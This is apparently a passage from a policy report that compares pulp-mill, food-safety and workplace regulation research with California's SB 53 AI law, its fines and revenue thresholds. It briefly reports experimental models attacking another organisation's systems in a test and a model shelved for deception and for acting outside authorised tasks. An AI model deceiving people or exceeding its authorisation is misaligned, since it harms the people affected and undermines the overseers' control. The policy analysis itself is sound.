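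Frontier AI developers employ lawyers and know which statutes apply to them, but they may not know what their own models are doing. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack from its victim, and a company can't report an incident within 15 days if it hasn't noticed it.

### Fourteen pulp mills

*Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton, 2003) compared 14 pulp mills in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States that used much the same technology. The study, conducted in 1998 and 1999, found no consistent difference between jurisdictions in how clean the mills were. American mills were not consistently cleaner, although American regulators had a reputation for detailed rules and heavy penalties and the other countries' regulators preferred to negotiate. Mills within a single state differed as much as mills in different countries. The three cleanest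 mills discharged an average of 1,088 kilograms of organic pollution a day, and the three dirtiest 4,769.

Legal limits did not explain much either. The nine American and Canadian mills with comparable permits discharged, on average, 38% of the organic pollution their permits allowed, and the dirtiest discharged 85%.

Mills whose parent companies had earned high profit margins in the early 1990s generally polluted less at the end of the decade, which explained some of the difference between mills. Current profits made no difference, presumably because profits took years to become equipment. The researchers also sorted managers into five types, from "environmental laggards" to "true believers", before analysing the pollution data. More committed managers seemed to run cleaner mills whatever the mill's finances. But richer parent companies also tended to have more committed managers (a correlation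 of 0.62), and 14 mills are too few to separate the two effects with much confidence.

In about 70 interviews for *Social Licence and Environmental Protection* (Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, 2002), mill officials talked a great deal about their neighbours and described a "social licence", meaning acceptance by local people, campaigners and the wider public. Managers at one mill said they feared the public and the media more than legal penalties, and tried to avoid anything "that could give you a bad name." The researchers could not measure the social pressure on each mill, so this part of the evidence rests on what managers said.

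Precise law still matters to how firms behave. American rules had forced mills to install a second stage of wastewater treatment in the 1970s, and British Columbia had ordered its mills to eliminate a group of chlorine compounds by the end of 2002. Its mills were more alike on those compounds than on anything else. The study therefore describes what firms did beyond minimum standards that regulators had spent thirty years building. AI developers also have reputations to protect, but they face no comparable standards, and people living nearby can't detect an unsafe test the way they can smell a mill's pollution.

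### What inspections and fines achieve

Gray and Shimshack (2011) reviewed research on pollution control, mostly in the United States, in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*. They found consistent evidence that inspections and penalties reduce later violations at the firm concerned, violations at other firms, and pollution. Shimshack's earlier review gives the samples and effect sizes for similar findings, and includes a finding from workplace safety.

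| Who | What regulators did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 77 US pulp and paper mills, 1982–85 | Inspected a mill | Organic water pollution up to 20% lower in the next quarter |
| 47 Canadian pulp and paper mills | Inspected, or seemed likely to | Discharges about 28% lower |
| 116 US pulp and paper mills, 1979–90 | Took one more action against a mill | Compliance with air rules about 10% higher |
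| 217 pulp and paper mills | Fined one mill | Violations across the state down by about two-thirds in the next year |
| 8,411 hazardous waste facilities | Raised possible fines 10- to 20-fold | Chance of a violation about 15% lower |
| US workplaces | Inspected for safety | Injuries down 19% in 1979–85, but only 1% in 1992–98 |

In the fourth and fifth rows, a single actual fine seems to have had a larger effect than a huge increase in the fines a regulator could impose. The industries and methods differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that firms respond more to regulators' actions than to the penalties statutes allow. The fine's effect also faded, to about 27% in the second year. Warning notices without a fine had little influence.

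The size of the fines alone can't explain their effect. Kagan and colleagues cite a count of 64 federal legal actions against American pulp and paper companies between 1975 and 1985, with an average fine of $89,437, a small sum for a pulp mill. In a survey of 233 firms that Shimshack describes, 89% could recall a penalty against another firm and 63% had acted in response. In related interviews, few managers could remember the amount. The researchers concluded that news of a fine mostly reminds managers to check their own operations and reassures those who comply that violators get caught.

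Every frontier developer would certainly hear about the first fine under an AI law. It is less clear that the fine would have the same effect on them as on mills, because many breaches at a mill are probably lapses that a reminder can fix, such as a badly maintained filter, while a developer that releases a model without a safeguard has usually chosen to do so.

The 116-mill study also found that plants with larger parent companies reacted less to inspections and more to enforcement actions than plants with smaller parent companies. SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. In *Written Testimony prepared for the House Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2019), Shimshack said that disclosure, voluntary programmes and advice can supplement inspections and fines but not replace them.

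### What small firms think compliance is

Most of that research covers large polluters. Small firms respond differently, and *Factors affecting food safety compliance within small and medium-sized enterprises* (Yapp and Fairman, 2006) gives the clearest account of how. Yapp and Fairman studied a set of catering businesses in England and Wales (81, judging by their figures). For each business, they read the local authority's inspection records, interviewed the owner and assessed the premises themselves.

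British food law then contained both kinds of duty. Some rules were exact. Kitchens needed washbasins with hot and cold water, and food that could grow dangerous bacteria had to stay at or below 8°C. A broader rule, called hazard analysis, required owners of businesses such as pubs and takeaways to identify any step that was "critical to ensuring food safety" and set up adequate procedures to control it. This is management-based regulation, the approach SB 53 uses.

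A quarter of the owners had never heard of hazard analysis. Of the rest, only a third had written anything down, and half of those had ever reviewed it, so about one business in eight had a written plan that anyone had looked at again. The law did not require a written plan, so the other businesses were not necessarily breaking it, but about 42% of owners didn't understand what the duty required them to do.

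This was partly because owners thought compliance meant finishing the jobs the inspector had listed at the last visit, whereas inspectors saw it as something a business does every day. More than two-thirds of owners waited for an outsider to find problems, and they also relied on inspectors to interpret the law. A duty to keep the premises "clean and maintained in good repair and condition" therefore meant very little to them until an inspector pointed out what needed fixing. One baker recalled an inspector who wanted screens over all the windows. The baker hadn't fitted them by the next inspection, and nobody mentioned it.

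Inspectors got better results by turning the broad duty of hazard analysis into a specific checklist. They ran seminars, made advisory visits and told owners what to put in the plan. But the owners then regarded the plan as the inspector's and depended on inspectors even more.

Precise wording in the regulations was not enough either. Some experienced cooks ignored thermometers, and one publican said of food temperatures, "I usually find the best test is the finger test". An exact number doesn't help if the owner hasn't read it or doesn't believe in it, and 83% of the businesses deliberately left some requirements undone because they distrusted the law or its inspectors. These businesses needed a person to give them specific instructions and explain the reasons for them.

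Other small trades look similar. HSE's *Making an impact on SME compliance behaviour*, research for Britain's workplace safety regulator, covered small hairdressers in six English local authorities. All of them believed they complied with the law, but actual compliance ranged from 19.5% to 61%. Talking to them in person was the most effective way to close the gap, and visits from local colleges' placement officers, who were not officials, also changed some habits. For *Inside the black box of food safety*, Brough, Davies and Johnstone (2015) interviewed 29 Australian food businesses that had just failed an inspection. The owners cared about food safety and wanted to follow the rules as officers had explained them. Davies noted in a presentation that councils saw repeated breaches as a bad record, while owners thought that fixing each one proved they had always complied.

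Only about 20% of the British food businesses thought a lack of money decided whether they complied, while about 54% said they lacked time. Yapp and Fairman suspected that both complaints were often excuses for a lack of interest.

### How large firms handle a broad duty

Only 16% of the food businesses had effective management systems, and most of those had more than 50 staff. A large company can do the work that the inspector did for the café. Its lawyers interpret the duty, its engineers write a procedure, and a committee, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, checks that people follow it. A broad duty can work well for such a company because the company knows its own operations better than any official who might write a checklist.

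The same staff can also exploit vagueness. OpenAI argued that its safeguards applied to GPT-5.3-Codex only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. That reading may be correct, but a publican would be unlikely to produce it. Advice will help a publican who gets hazard analysis wrong, usually because he has failed to understand it, but it will not help much if a company understands the duty and prefers the narrow reading. Yapp and Fairman concluded that few, if any, of the businesses they studied were "amoral calculators", a term from earlier research for firms that break the law whenever it is profitable. Nobody has studied AI developers closely enough to say the same of them.

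A large company's use of subsidiaries also matters. Shimshack cites a study of about 2,000 chemical plants in which subsidiaries' plants released more toxic waste than the others, presumably because liability rules shield the parent company. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue along with a developer's own in defining a "large" developer, so a developer can't escape the main duties by putting its models in a small subsidiary.

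### Revenue as a stand-in for capacity

SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold rests on the assumption that a company with that much revenue can afford lawyers, auditors and security staff. Revenue is easy to check, and the assumption is usually right. But a startup with $50 million in revenue and $5 billion from investors can spend more on safety than a company with $600 million in revenue and heavy debts.

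Research on small firms supports using some threshold but not relying on a single figure. HSE's *Costs of compliance with health and safety regulations in SME's* found that costs fell disproportionately on firms of some sizes, and that the size at which this began varied from law to law. According to Food Standards Agency research, smaller businesses tend to comply less, but size alone is not always a useful guide. *Small business owner’s capability to manage regulation and its relationship with compliance* (2011), based on interviews with 111 owners, argues that a rule's burden depends on the owner's ability to handle it as well as on the rule itself.

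SB 53 partly follows this logic by dividing developers into two tiers. Singer and colleagues say the choice of which companies to cover is one of the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

The cost of AI safety duties is hard to state in dollars. OpenAI said in August 2026 that tighter security for training and testing had taken "substantial engineering work", used a meaningful amount of computing and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The company gave no figure. A year earlier, it had argued in a letter, also published on its website: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

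A fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller firm's revenue. A safeguard costing $10 million would take 2% of yearly revenue from a developer at SB 53's $500 million threshold, and about 0.03% from one with $36.5 billion.

### A fine against a month's delay

The larger of those two invented developers earns $100 million a day. Suppose its published framework requires the $10 million safeguard before release, and the safeguard takes 30 days to build. The new model would bring in an extra $5 million a day, so the delay would cost $150 million and keeping the promise would cost $160 million in all.

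Suppose there is a 20% chance that the state proves a breach if the company releases the model without the safeguard. Under SB 53, the expected fine is 20% of $1 million, or $200,000. The table makes the same comparison for other laws, as if each contained this duty and a court imposed the maximum fine. The SB 1047 figure assumes a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train.

| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine at a 20% chance | Chance at which the expected fine reaches $160 million |
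|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $0.2 million | Never |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | $0.6 million | Never |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), first violation | $100 million | $20 million | Never |
| EU AI Act | $1.1 billion | $219 million | 15% |

Only the European fine would make waiting more profitable than releasing the model immediately. If the duty were vague enough to halve the state's chance of winning, the expected European fine would fall to $110 million and the company would no longer wait. Under SB 53, the expected fine would fall from $200,000 to $100,000, and the company would release the model immediately in either case.

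The $1 million cap on fines makes more sense for paperwork. If an incident report takes $50,000 of staff time, an expected fine of $200,000 for not filing is reason enough to file, unless the report is likely to lead to a lawsuit.

Fines are only part of what a company stands to lose from a serious incident. Suppose one would cost the developer $5 billion in lost customers, lawsuits and interrupted research. If the safeguard cuts the chance of an incident by four percentage points, it saves the company an expected $200 million, which is more than it costs, so the company should build it even without a law. If it cuts the chance by only one point, it saves the company $50 million, which is less than it costs. But if the incident would also do $20 billion of damage to other people, that one-point reduction is worth $250 million to everyone together, well above the cost. The reason for a law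 is that the company doesn't bear the damage to others, and a $1 million fine is too small to make up the difference.

The calculation assumes that a company simply weighs costs against benefits, and the behavior of pulp mills gives reason to doubt that. Fines of under $100,000 seem to have changed how mills behaved across whole states. But releasing a flagship AI model involves larger sums and gets more attention from senior managers.

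### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On August 11, 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to Governor Newsom. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked the state to treat a developer as compliant with its state duties if it had voluntarily signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. He also asked the state to exempt smaller developers from requirements that large companies were better placed to bear. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the tech industry.

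A year later, on August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. According to Chen, it wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential data, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. No other major AI lab had called for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

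How much OpenAI changed its position depends on what it had opposed. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, while Chen dates its opposition to 2024, when the bill under debate was SB 1047. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026) points out that the 2025 letter never mentions SB 53, and calls the new position a change of emphasis. The change began before the hack. In May, two months earlier, Bordelon's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) reported that Lehane was persuading Democratic-led states to pass laws that would advance his plan for a national framework.

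The July hack seems to explain what OpenAI asked for. Most kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 require actual harm, whereas OpenAI's proposal covers conduct that "could" cause a breach, so it would probably have covered the hack. The proposal's trigger is fairly exact, but its wording doesn't specify how closely a developer must monitor or how quickly it must act on what it sees.

On a generous reading, OpenAI had seen what its models could do and wanted everyone to take precautions. It had already paused some work and slowed some training, and in September it backed bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. Those bills would also let outsiders assess OpenAI.

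Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, gave Quiroz-Gutierrez the other interpretation of OpenAI's proposal. He said new duties would make rivals spend heavily on staff and monitoring, building a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI had already paid for much of what it was proposing, so the duty would cost it less than it would cost a competitor that had done nothing. But the duty would not hold back the smallest firms if legislators put it in the tier that starts at $500 million in revenue. The burden would fall on companies just above that threshold, or on startups if legislators extended the duty to every frontier developer.

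Kimura thought both readings could be true at once, and the motives may be hard to separate even inside the company. A firm that slows its own research to make it safer has a commercial reason to want its rivals slowed as well. The managers who were reassured by other firms' fines had a similar concern about their competitors. One test of OpenAI's motives would be whether it supports exempting smaller developers from the monitoring duty, as it urged for state rules in 2025. The motive matters less for implementation, because a company that asks for a duty it already performs will probably carry it out. It is harder to predict what its competitors would do.

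### A release that no specific order stopped

Reuters reported on September 28, 2026, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

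SB 53 sets no passing score for such tests, and no regulator is known to have ordered OpenAI to hold the model back. The law's fines can't explain the decision either, if a month's delay costs anything like the hypothetical $150 million. So a company can choose a costly step on its own judgement, much as the pulp mills polluted far less than their permits allowed.

Several pressures could have produced that judgement. The state was investigating OpenAI over the hack, eight weeks earlier the EU had gained the power to fine it, and the company had its own framework to follow. The simplest explanation is commercial, because a model that deceives its users and acts outside its instructions is a worse product, and customers would have noticed. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay was probably short.

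This makes the episode weak evidence about risks that customers never see. A lapse in monitoring a model used only inside the company draws no complaints until something goes wrong, and the July attack came from experimental models in a test. Companies can also change their standards without a legislature's approval. OpenAI's safety staff set the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet, and could have set it lower.

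### When detail can replace resources

A precise duty can make up for a firm's lack of expertise when somebody already knows what good practice is. The owner of a takeaway doesn't need to understand bacteria to keep a fridge below 8°C, and a small AI developer doesn't need a policy department to file an incident form with clear definitions. A rich company that wants to carry out a broad duty can pay people to work out the details. In these cases specificity and resources partly substitute for each other, so legislators should write the most exact duties for the firms with the least money and expertise.

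Specific duties and resources cannot substitute for each other when a task is expensive or nobody has mastered it. Requiring a developer to monitor every training run continuously does not provide the computing power or engineers to do it, just as deadlines did not fill posts at US agencies. Without detailed requirements, a wealthy developer may build excellent monitoring for the failures it worries about and none for those that would embarrass it. OpenAI's proposed duty needs both resources and detail, including a much clearer account of what counts as adequate monitoring.

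A developer with enough money and a clear instruction may still choose not to comply. To enforce a broad duty on a large company, the state would then need a penalty closer to the European scale and staff who could inspect the company's internal records. A developer just over the $500 million threshold might benefit more from a visit by an engineer who has already built a monitoring system than from a larger penalty or an inspection.
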